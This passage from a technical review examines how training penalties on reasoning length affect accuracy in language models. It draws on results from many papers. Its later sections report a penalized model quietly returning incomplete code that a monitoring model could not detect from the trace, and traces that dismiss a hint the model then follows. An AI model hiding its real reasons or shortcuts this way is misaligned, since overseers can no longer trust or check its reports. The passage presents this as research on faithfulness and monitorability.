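The real models behaved much like this. In most settings, leakage increased with length, so sample accuracy stopped rising or began to fall while mode accuracy kept rising. For the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-1.7B, leakage on MATH-500 was also high at the shortest lengths, but mode accuracy was low there too, so the models hadn't settled on any one answer. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't show this higher leakage at short lengths.

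Extra reasoning probably moves a model's most common answer towards the right one by giving the model more chances to notice a tempting mistake. But each extra step is also a chance to make a slip or abandon a correct result. Independent slips lead to different wrong answers, which can spread the answers out. Responses cut off by the token limit may add to the spread.

The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. The version with the highest sample accuracy is best for someone who takes a single answer, but someone who takes a majority vote over many answers may do better with a version that writes more, if the extra accuracy justifies generating many long answers.

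### Dropping the longest answers from training

Another way to shorten answers is to choose which ones the model learns from. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, in *Sample More to Think Less*, introduced Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which samples a large group of answers to each problem and trains only on some of them, such as the shortest 8 of 16, by giving the rest an advantage of zero. A second version keeps the answers with the most reward per token.

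On Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, GFPO cut "length inflation" by up to 85% while preserving accuracy on mathematics, science and programming. The 85% applies only to the length that GRPO adds. If GRPO lengthened answers from 10,000 to 14,000 tokens, an 85% cut would bring them down to 10,600, about 24% shorter than GRPO's. Training took 7% longer, and the resulting model responded about 30% faster. *Sample More to Think Less* reports that on LiveCodeBench, GRPO had made answers much longer without making them more accurate, so the added length was no sign of better programming. When GFPO kept 6 of 8 answers, length fell only modestly, which suggests that the method needs large groups to supply enough short answers.

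*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes a failed attempt to reproduce this shortening. The researchers kept the shortest 8 of 16 answers when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the DeepSeek model, and both models wrote longer answers than they did under DAPO with no length penalty. GFPO seemed to shorten answers early in training only because the software logged the average length after discarding the long ones.

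They suggest that GFPO failed because it never discourages long wrong answers. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports this idea. In one of its experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nothing from answers longer than a target of about 4,000 tokens, whether right or wrong. After about 200 steps, it began writing answers longer than the target, and most of them were wrong. Phi-4-reasoning may have avoided this because it started with different habits, but neither study tests that.

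### When accuracy collapses

A length penalty can work well at first and then badly damage the model. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and Arora and Zanette's penalty, with α set to 0.2. Answers initially shrank to about 55% of their original length with no loss in average accuracy, but accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. The table compares the original model with the one trained with this penalty for the same number of steps as the paper's own method.

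| Benchmark | Length before | Length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2,370 | 250 | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| GPQA | 8,741 | 732 | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| MATH-500 | 5,577 | 507 | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 9,452 | 874 | 91.3% | 75.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 15,326 | 2,037 | 74.1% | 32.1% |

With the length penalty, the model used about 90% fewer tokens on every benchmark. Its accuracy fell slightly on the primary-school problems in GSM8K but sharply on competition problems, so a developer who tested only on GSM8K would have thought the penalty worked very well. Accuracy on GPQA also held up, perhaps partly because models can guess on its multiple-choice questions.

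Arora and Zanette's work offers a likely cause. They avoided dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, because the division cancels out the choice of a small α. Suppose every answer to a problem is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer has an advantage of:

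(1 − (1 − α/2)) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The strength α has canceled out. With α at 0.05, the shortest answer would get an advantage of about 0.03 under Arora and Zanette's method, but it gets 1.73 under GRPO. A correct answer gets the same advantage when only 4 of 16 are correct, so GRPO rewards the model as strongly for being brief on an easy problem as for solving a hard one. When Arora and Zanette trained a model with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the length and accuracy of its answers both dropped sharply.

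To remedy this, Dai and colleagues applied the penalty only to the 20% of problems in each batch that the model solved most reliably, and rewarded correctness alone on the rest. Training stayed stable for at least 100 steps. The resulting model used about 47% fewer tokens than the original, and average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.4%. GRPO without the penalty reached 82.3%, so the gain over ordinary training was about one point.

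*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) calls it an open question why penalties applied only to correct answers resist collapse. Evidently they don't always, because collapse occurred under Dai and colleagues' penalty, which also applied only to correct answers. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy falls because of poor optimization and that a simple penalty is enough. Their only length penalty was to cut answers off, but they changed other parts of the training, for example by normalizing rewards across the whole batch. Their models wrote over 70% less and were more accurate than those from earlier shortening methods. This fits the idea that dividing by each group's standard deviation causes much of the problem.

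The effect on accuracy also depends on how hard the training problems are. Wu and colleagues split their problems by whether the model solved them more than half the time. When they trained only on the harder problems, answers shrank too early and accuracy collapsed. Training only on the easier ones was stable and did about as well on AIME 2025 as training on all the problems. Correct answers to hard problems are rare, so each one gets a large advantage. Since the ones that earn a reward are also all short, the model can learn to be brief instead of learning to reason.

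Dai and colleagues reported the opposite danger, that overly easy problems make length collapse quickly. The two findings could both hold if the form of the penalty matters. Wu and colleagues gave full reward to any correct answer under a fixed target length, so a model that met the target gained nothing by writing less. Dai and colleagues' penalty always gave the most reward to the shortest correct answer, so the model always had an incentive to shorten its correct answers further.

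### Adapting to the limit, then recovering

Wu and colleagues' experiments also show that the same run can look like a failure or a success depending on when someone tests it. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with several length-based rewards, and every run went through two stages. In the first, average length fell quickly, in some cases from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. In the second, length stayed roughly flat while accuracy kept changing and often recovered, so a length curve would not have shown most of the later improvement.

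The result also depended on the token budget, the number of tokens the model could use in the test. With a budget of 2,000, the aggressive Kimi penalty did best because it trained the model to finish in time. With 32,000, the same penalty led to a collapse in reasoning performance. Laser, a milder reward that gives a bonus to correct answers below a target length, lowered accuracy at first under the large budget, but accuracy later recovered. A tight budget favours penalized models even if they reason worse. A model that needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem will always fail with a budget of 2,000, while a less reliable model that uses 1,800 can sometimes succeed.

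Wu and colleagues got the best trade-off when they capped training answers at their target length of about 4,000 tokens. A similar limit eventually made accuracy unstable in experiments by Wang, Yu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used easier problems and 24 answers per problem, which gave the model more correct answers to learn from and may explain the difference.

They then used these lessons to train seven Qwen3 models with larger limits suited to each. The table shows results on AIME 2025. "At least one right" is the share of problems a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

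| Model | Mean accuracy | At least one right | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| 1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,700 → 11,200 |
| 4B Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| 4B Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| 8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
| 30B Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |
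| 30B Thinking | 84.2% → 86.3% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 17,300 → 14,800 |

Every model wrote less, and none had lower mean accuracy. Only the smallest model's accuracy rose dramatically, and it had been writing nearly 15,000 tokens per answer while getting most answers wrong. For three of the larger models, the number of problems solved at least once fell. These models seem to have become more consistent on problems they could already solve, while losing some they had solved only occasionally. However, there were only 30 problems, and each of these models lost just one or two.

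Models trained to write shorter completions on mathematics also wrote shorter ones in other subjects, with slightly lower accuracy. On a private benchmark covering ten domains, the 30-billion-parameter Instruct model's average length fell by about a third and its accuracy from 25.2% to 24.9%. The Thinking version's length fell by 13% and its accuracy from 30.7% to 30.0%. Training directly on another kind of task can instead raise accuracy. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that a simple length penalty made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more accurate and more concise on a yes-or-no task about stories. The researchers suspect that a penalty would be harder to balance for long pieces of writing.

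### Rewarding length without checking answers

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, went further and removed correctness from the reward altogether. Their reward had one part for presenting the answer as valid mathematics and another for length, which was highest at half the token limit. With x as the answer's length divided by the limit:

length reward = 1 − (1 − 2x)² when x is at most 0.5

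length reward = 1 − 2(2x − 1)² when x is above 0.5

The limit was 3,072 tokens, so an answer of 1,536 tokens received the full length reward of 1. An answer of 768 tokens received 0.75, and one that reached the limit received −1. Answers in the wrong format could not receive a positive total reward.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for format and length raised its average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 36.6% to 56.8%. An otherwise similar run that rewarded correct answers reached 53.0%. Across six models, rewarding format and length produced scores between 92% and 107% of those produced by rewarding correct answers.

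Rewarding format alone already brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 51.6% accuracy, so this result doesn't prove that length is a good substitute for correctness. Over 85% of the improvement came in about the first 15 training steps, while the model was learning to present its answers properly and cut redundant text. The length reward added another 5.2 points for this model but only 0.1 for the 72-billion-parameter version. It added 5.3 points for a Llama-based model, though rewarding correct answers was still better by 3 points.

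The target length also didn't need to be precise. Average scores stayed between 55.4% and 57.4% when the peak was set anywhere from 40% to 80% of the limit, or about 1,200 to 2,500 tokens. Since such different targets worked about equally well, the reward is unlikely to be matching length to the amount of reasoning a problem needs. It probably works mainly by keeping the model from giving very short or very long answers. When the researchers set the peak at 10% of the limit, answers kept shrinking and accuracy fell after an initial rise. When they reproduced another group's reward, which increased steadily with length and was added to a reward for correctness, 52.9% of answers hit the limit by step 54 and accuracy dropped badly.

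Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew by 14% while its accuracy improved by 10.5%. Xin and colleagues conclude that length "serves as a proxy for reasoning complexity rather than redundancy". However, they rewarded the model directly for approaching the target length, so its answers would probably have grown even if its reasoning had not improved. They also found that some outputs repeated phrases, possibly because the added length earned more reward.

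A better explanation for the success is that the model could already solve many of the problems. Before this training, it solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and 63.3% at least once in 64 attempts. Rewarding tidy, complete answers of moderate length can help such a model reach those solutions more often. Xin and colleagues accept that the method would do little for a model without that ability, since the reward doesn't indicate which answers are right.

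## Do shorter answers keep the essential steps or only use fewer words?

Park and colleagues hold that a shorter program is more likely to contain just the essential steps. But an answer can get shorter in several ways, some of which don't keep those steps. The model may stop repeating itself, put the same steps into fewer words, leave out steps or checks, or work out more of the answer internally without writing it down. All four look the same on a length curve. Experiments suggest that models often write far more than they need to reach a correct answer, but that training them to write less can also remove useful work.

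### Four ways to shorten one calculation

Each shorter version below makes one kind of change to the same original answer for 17 × 24.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | First I multiply 17 by 20, which gives 340. Then I multiply 17 by 4, which gives 68. Adding them gives 408. So 340 plus 68 is 408. As a check, 408 divided by 24 is 17. The answer is 408. |
| Repetition removed | First I multiply 17 by 20, which gives 340. Then I multiply 17 by 4, which gives 68. Adding them gives 408. As a check, 408 divided by 24 is 17. The answer is 408. |
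| Terser wording | 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. Sum: 408. 340 + 68 = 408. Check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17. Answer: 408. |
| Check dropped | First I multiply 17 by 20, which gives 340. Then I multiply 17 by 4, which gives 68. Adding them gives 408. So 340 plus 68 is 408. The answer is 408. |
| Computation moved inside | The answer is 408. |

All five versions are correct, so a grader would give them the same reward. But if the model had mistakenly written 58 instead of 68, the sum would have come to 398, and the model could have caught the error only in the versions with the division.

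Several tests can help tell these changes apart. One is to cut the trace early and ask for the answer. A model cut off after "Adding them gives 408" will still answer 408, so it doesn't need the rest of the trace to reach that answer. However, this test can't distinguish checking from repetition, because a check changes the answer only when there is a mistake to find.

Another test deletes one step at a time to see which ones matter. It may miss important steps that can substitute for each other. If an answer states the same sum twice, for example, deleting either statement does no harm because the other remains.

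If a long and a short answer follow the same plan, making the same calculations in the same order, they differ only in wording. Wang and Reid compared such pairs and found little difference in accuracy for most reasoning models.

Harder or unfamiliar problems help reveal missing checks because the model makes more mistakes on them. A researcher can detect hidden computation by asking for the answer with no trace. A model that still gets 408 must have done the multiplication internally or remembered the result.

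### How much of a trace does the model need?

*How Much Thinking is Enough?*, from May 2026, applies the early-cutting test to four reasoning models. The researchers split each correct trace into steps, at paragraph breaks and before words such as "so", "wait" and "however". They stopped the model after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and made it answer immediately each time. If a trace has N steps and the answer is first correct after step k, then:

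redundancy = 1 − k/N

A 20-step trace that yields the correct answer after step 4 has a redundancy of 80%.

The test covered 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem. As a second measure, the researchers gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, and asked it for the answer. The table shows average redundancy under both measures.

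| Model | GSM8K, model itself | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | MATH-500, model itself | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough to answer the problem in at least half of the correct traces. One problem was to find the domain of log x², the values of x for which it is defined. The first step of R1's trace was enough to answer it, but the model wrote 85 more. It derived the same result in other ways, discussed which base the logarithm had, and tried a different reading of the formula before returning to its original answer.

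Less of the reasoning could be cut on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest of MATH-500's five levels, the average number of steps needed rose from 1.6 to 19.0 for R1 and from 1.0 to 30.5 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Redundancy at the hardest level still ranged from 46% to 85%. But some long traces could not be cut at all, such as a 45-step conversion between number bases in which stopping at any earlier point lost the answer.

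### What these cuts can miss

A model can answer correctly after its reasoning is cut short, even if the remaining text was incomplete. In a problem about seating people around a table, the first of 141 steps only set up the counting method, but that was enough to produce the correct answer, so the model that answered must have done the counting itself. The researchers acknowledge that they measured how much of the text a model needs to reach the answer, not whether writing the rest was unnecessary.

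The gap between Qwen3's 90.9% and GPT-4o-mini's 31.0% on the same traces suggests the same thing. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at interpreting its own style of reasoning. It may also just be better at mathematics and able to finish a problem from a short start. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't test the models without a trace, which would show how many problems each could already solve.

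The researchers also tried a simple stopping rule that didn't require the correct answer. It stopped R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often restates an intermediate figure before finishing the calculation.

The researchers also deleted single steps, which changed the answer in only 80 of 8,507 cases on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because the end of a trace usually states the result. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of a trace was always enough to recover the answer. The model can therefore still copy the answer when a step is deleted from the middle. A more demanding test would delete the step and have the model regenerate everything after it.

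The paper also offers a proof that rewarding only correctness makes endless reasoning optimal. In its mathematical model, a problem requires K successful steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and longer answers aren't penalized. The proof fails if the reasoner can tell when an attempt has succeeded. It could then stop after the Kth success, which takes K/p attempts on average (six if K is 3 and p is 0.5), and always be right. If it can't tell, endless reasoning is optimal, but the further attempts aren't redundant because they raise the chance of a correct answer.

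### When long answers fail and when they idle

The same study's comparison of accuracy across ten length bands, which includes wrong answers as well as right ones, covers all four models. These are the MATH-500 results for four of the bands:

| Model | Shortest band | Most accurate band | Ninth band | Longest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
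| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% |

The researchers conclude that R1 and its distilled version write more when they have trouble with a problem, while QwQ and Qwen3 do so by default. If so, shortening would mostly remove harmless checking and repetition from Qwen3's longest answers, but would mostly cut off failed attempts in R1's.

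Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% in the second length band to between 69% and 78% in the fourth to ninth, then recovered in the longest, so the paper's description of it as "essentially flat" is too strong. Each band contains only 45 answers, so one answer changes a band's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and the bands mix easy and hard problems.

Part of the contrast between the two models could also come from how the test applied its token limit. The study reports a limit of 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3's longest answers averaged 8,898 words, so the limit evidently didn't apply to Qwen3's full output. It may have applied to R1, whose longest answers averaged 4,525 words, and some of those may have counted as wrong because they were cut off before they finished.

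### Models that shorten their reasoning on request

A model can also learn to fit its reasoning to a given length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained DeepScaleR-1.5B on mathematics problems with an added instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. The reward was:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer received a reward of 1, and missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduced the reward by 0.3. The researchers then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the target as a maximum.

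L1-Max did well even with short answers. On four mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 46.2% with 720 tokens per answer, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model of the same size without reasoning training, averaged 41.0% with 752. At slightly longer lengths, L1-Max also beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, by 47.8% to 45.6%. Training on long reasoning had apparently made the model good at short reasoning too. But L1's training also included a large set of competition problems, which may account for much of its advantage. A fairer comparison would be with the ordinary Qwen model after training it on the same problems with short answers.

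Cutting off the trace of L1's starting model gives a more informative comparison. When Aggarwal and Welleck forced that model to stop at 512 or 1,024 tokens, it was 20 to 25 percentage points less accurate than L1 with the same limit. L1 had therefore learned to complete a solution in the space available, not just to write the opening of a long trace.

However, L1 cut checking more than the rest of its reasoning in its short solutions. Words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones, so the longer answers, with eight times as many tokens, contained about 16 times as many of these words.

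Some of the text L1 cut was useful, because accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the length doubled. The same pattern appeared on GPQA science questions and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, though L1 was trained on neither. The relation was weaker on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, probably because recalling a fact takes less reasoning.

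### The same length, with and without the needed steps

Two training methods can shorten answers to almost the same length but affect accuracy very differently. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared several methods after 800 training steps in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. In the table, "relative penalty" is Arora and Zanette's penalty on long correct answers. GR³ is Li, Lou and colleagues' own method, which multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as an answer gets longer than average.

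| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| Limit of about 4,000 tokens | 86.5% | 1,438 | 32.5% | 3,419 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.01 | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
| Relative penalty, α = 0.2 | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |
| GR³ | 88.7% | 2,405 | 44.0% | 8,760 |

On MATH-500, the token limit and the weaker relative penalty both led to answers of about 1,400 tokens, but the model trained with the limit was more than ten points more accurate. Evidently the limit removed only text the model could do without, while the penalty also removed something it needed. Li and colleagues say the penalty favors "shallow reasoning" on easier problems. This may be because the model answers easy problems correctly more often, so the pressure to be brief is strongest there.

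The penalized models did as well as GRPO on AIME, so testing only on harder problems would have missed this damage. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found most of the damage on competition problems. Researchers therefore have to test on both easy and hard problems to find out whether training removed needed steps.

Other results suggest that models can write much less without losing accuracy, even on hard problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, generated 16 answers per problem and trained on eight, favoring short correct answers and long wrong ones. Training then made the short correct answers more likely and the long wrong ones less likely. On three harder benchmarks, answers were 33% to 38% shorter than with GRPO, about the same reduction as on two easier ones. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 40.8% as its average answer fell from 9,674 to 6,285 tokens,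 while Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.1%.

Some of this reduction has little to do with how the model reaches correct answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's wrong answers got 38% shorter and its correct ones 23% shorter. A model that stops sooner on problems it can't solve will write less on average, even if its correct solutions keep every step. Without comparing their plans, it is hard to say whether the correct solutions lost repetition, wordy phrasing or checks.

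### Can the computation move out of sight?

Most language models pass each token through their layers once. A looped language model passes it through the same layers several times before choosing the next token, so it can do more computation without writing more text. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, Williams and Tureci (2026) trained a looped model called Ouro to make better use of these repeated passes.

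Ouro passes each token through its layers four times and can predict the next token after every pass. Ordinary GRPO directly reinforces only the prediction from the last pass. RLTT instead reinforces a weighted sum of the predictions from all four, so that the earlier passes also learn to favor tokens that lead to correct answers. Both methods rewarded only correctness, but Ouro's answers became much shorter with RLTT than with GRPO.

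The version with 2.6 billion parameters also became more accurate. Its scores on MATH-500 under different token limits were:

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 3,072 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.4% | 71.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| RLTT | 78.4% | 86.0% | 87.4% | 89.8% |

Much of RLTT's advantage under the tightest token limit comes from finishing in time, since the gap shrinks from 36 points to 9 as the limit rises. But the remaining gap suggests that the model also became better at mathematics. When Williams and Tureci allowed only two passes per token, the RLTT model scored 81.2%, more than the GRPO model scored with four passes and the same token limit, so the early passes had evidently become more useful.

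The shorter answers used less internal computation in total, because both methods made the same number of passes per token, so we can't conclude that all the missing text had moved inside the model. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to count the ways to color eight regions around a point with four colors so that neighboring regions differed. Both versions wrote out the essential calculation, (4 − 1)⁸ + (4 − 1) = 6,564. The GRPO version then tested the formula on smaller cases, made a counting mistake, corrected it and confirmed the result several times. The RLTT version was shorter mostly because it left out these checks.

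Looped models also make token counts a poor measure of computation. Williams and Tureci calculate that the larger Ouro model needs 2.63 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-4B.

### Shortcuts under a length penalty

A length penalty can change how a model approaches a task from the start. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty, then asked it to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text with one misspelled word, "independant". The original model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalized model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. It returned to checking word by word when the prompt told it to think step by step, so it had kept the ability but no longer used it by default.

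A heavily penalized version of the model took a different shortcut on a programming task. It had to move one method out of a class, a container for related code, and return the whole revised program. It made the change but often returned an incomplete program, leaving out later methods that only needed to be copied. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing, the model included that method and its accuracy recovered. Another language model couldn't detect the shortcut from the thinking trace, because the trace didn't mention it.

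The two experiments cover only a few tasks and one small model, but they show why accuracy on mathematics is not enough to judge a length penalty. The penalized model's scores on AIME 2025 held steady during training, even though it had learned behaviors that caused errors elsewhere.

### Do shorter traces hide more?

A trace is called faithful if it reveals what led the model to its answer. In one common test, researchers give the model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, a faithful trace should show that the hint influenced the answer.

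Arora and Zanette reported that length penalties made traces less faithful on such a test. The team that ran the spelling experiment found the opposite in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning on mathematics, the more often its traces acknowledged relying on the hint.

The results disagree mainly because each group defined a faithful trace differently. Arora and Zanette searched for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later researchers had a language model judge whether the trace used the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that includes the professor's view, followed by an insistence on thinking independently, counts as faithful under the keyword search but not under the later definition. When the later researchers applied their own definition to Arora and Zanette's trained models, faithfulness rose with the penalty.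 When they searched for keywords instead, they largely reproduced the earlier result. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the scores considerably.

Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose that before training with a penalty, out of every 100 answers that switch to the hinted option, 40 have traces that mention the hint without relying on it and 20 have traces that openly rely on it. After training, 10 mention it without relying on it and 35 openly rely on it. Mentions have fallen from 60 to 45, while open reliance has risen from 20 to 35. The stricter definition, which counts only open reliance, seems better suited to the question, because a trace that dismisses a hint the model then follows is misleading.

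Shorter answers explain only part of the increase in faithfulness. The researchers calculated how faithful the original Qwen3-4B would have been if its answers had had the same lengths as those of the most heavily penalized version. The difference in length accounted for only about 41% of the improvement, and they couldn't explain the rest. The penalized model was also more likely to confirm that it had used the hint when asked directly, at least where its trace had mentioned the hint. The researchers had expected a penalty to encourage omissions, and a trace can still omit an important decision, as the shortcut in the programming task shows.

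The effect may also depend on how training shortens the traces. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three methods in the same training set-up: a hard token limit, L1's target lengths, and a length penalty relative to the model's other answers. As its title indicates, shortening a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make its traces less faithful or harder to monitor.

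## Can length during training predict later capability?

Developers who want to stop weak training runs early need a measurement that predicts how good the final model will be. Park and colleagues proposed completion length, but neither their results nor the other training curves below show that it predicts final capability. Length is more useful as a warning that a run may be going wrong.

### What a forecast requires

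A forecast has to use completion lengths from early in training to predict scores from later. It also has to compare runs that start from the same model, because models can differ in both length and ability before training begins. Including length has to make the forecast more accurate than early reward and validation accuracy alone would. Validation accuracy is the model's score on problems that developers hold back from training and use to test the model at intervals during the run.

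Park and colleagues' analysis doesn't meet these conditions. It mainly relates length to scores at the end of training, probably pools different models, and compares length with final reward instead of early validation accuracy.

*To Think or Not to Think* compares several versions of the same model, but only after training. It uses Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained with either plain GRPO or one of three methods that adjust length to the problem: the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), a difficulty-based method called DAST, and the paper's own, CARE. For each problem, CARE checks whether the shorter or the longer half of the sampled answers was more accurate, then rewards shorter or longer answers accordingly. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per answer on four mathematics benchmarks.

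| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAST | 38.6%, 11,938 tokens | 44.1%, 11,811 tokens | 57.0%, 9,350 tokens |
| GRPO | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens |
| ALP | 42.3%, 9,862 tokens | 54.9%, 7,389 tokens | 58.8%, 8,292 tokens |
| CARE | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

After subtracting each model size's average length and accuracy, the correlation between length and accuracy is r ≈ −0.94. In these results, shorter answers go with higher scores even among versions of the same model. DAST accounts for much of this, and without it r weakens to about −0.70. Truncation probably contributes too, because the test stopped answers at 16,384 tokens. The 4B model trained with DAST averaged about 14,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, so many of its answers must have come close to the limit or hit it.

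Even a correlation of −0.94 would not help a developer decide whether to stop a run at step 50, because the lengths come from the finished models' answers. Those answers are to the same benchmarks that supply the scores, so anyone who has them can grade them directly and doesn't need to predict the scores from length.

### When fewer failures shorten the average

Mean length can also follow accuracy automatically. Suppose correct answers average 2,000 tokens and wrong ones 6,000. If p is the share of answers that are correct:

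mean length = 2,000 × p + 6,000 × (1 − p) = 6,000 − 4,000 × p

If correct answers average 2,000 tokens and wrong answers average 6,000, the mean length falls from 4,000 to 3,000 tokens when accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, although neither kind of answer gets shorter. Even if both kinds grew by 300 tokens, the mean would still fall, to 3,300.

As long as the two averages stay fixed, length and accuracy have a correlation of exactly −1. Length would then look like an excellent predictor, but it would give no new information to a developer who already has the accuracy curve.

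*GlyphBench* (2026), which introduces a set of environments for reinforcement learning, seems to contain a real case. The researchers tested a model before and after training on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Accuracy rose, and the average answer fell from about 12,100 to 7,700 tokens. The share of answers that hit the limit also fell, from 22.55% to 6.54%. Taking those answers out of both averages gives the mean length of the rest:

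before training: (12,100 − 0.2255 × 32,000) / 0.7745 ≈ 6,300

after training: (7,700 − 0.0654 × 32,000) / 0.9346 ≈ 6,000

Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from the model hitting the limit less often. The model may still have become more concise on individual problems, because the answers it now finishes probably include some long ones to hard problems. Training on mathematics or code also reduced truncation, so the researchers conclude that less truncation alone doesn't explain why some kinds of training worked better than others.

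### Testing whether length adds anything

A regression could test length properly. It would predict each run's final benchmark score from measurements taken at a fixed early point, such as a tenth of the way through training:

final score = a + b × early reward + c × early validation accuracy + d × early length + error

Each starting model would have its own constant a, so that the gap between strong and weak models couldn't count as predictive success. The researcher would fit the equation to all runs except one, predict the excluded run's score, and repeat this for every run, both with and without the length term. Length would be nearly useless if adding it reduced the typical error only from 3.0 points to 2.9, but worth watching if the error fell to 2.0.

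Researchers have to choose the early point in advance, because anyone who tries many points is likely to find one that works by chance. Early rewards are comparable only between runs that use the same tests. Park and colleagues' runs would be enough for a reasonable first attempt if their logs include early lengths and validation scores.

Validation performance is already a good predictor of downstream capability, so length would need to be compared with it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that runs with larger batches, higher token limits or larger models did better on downstream benchmarks, and that the runs ranked similarly on those benchmarks and on their validation curves.

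A test that takes less compute could use individual problems within a single run. Mao and colleagues already forecast, before each training step, whether a model will solve a given problem always, sometimes or never. Their method uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates how likely a problem is to move between these three states. For example, if the model sometimes solved a problem last time, and the problem has an estimated 70% chance of staying in that state, the method forecasts a 70% chance of the same result at the next step. Sampling the model's answers then shows whether the forecast was right.

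These forecasts use only past rewards. A researcher could add the length of earlier answers to the same problem and see whether the forecasts improve. This test would provide thousands of predictions per run instead of one. An improvement would show only that length helps predict the next few steps on problems the model has already attempted, and length might still fail to predict a benchmark score hundreds of steps later.

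### Curves that point in different directions

*SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which rising length accompanied both success and failure. The method trains on short answers before longer ones, so that processors don't sit idle waiting for the last few answers in a batch. It has two modes. When the model is updated, the "on-policy" mode discards unfinished answers and starts them again. The "partial" mode keeps the unfinished text and lets the updated model continue it.

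On logic puzzles, scores jumped in the first 25 steps while length fell to its lowest point, as Llama-3.1-8B learned the required format. In on-policy mode, the model then improved faster than under ordinary training and began writing long answers about 150 steps earlier. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that early length predicts success. But early growth was not a reliable sign, because in partial mode length rose sharply soon after the start, and performance fell and never recovered.

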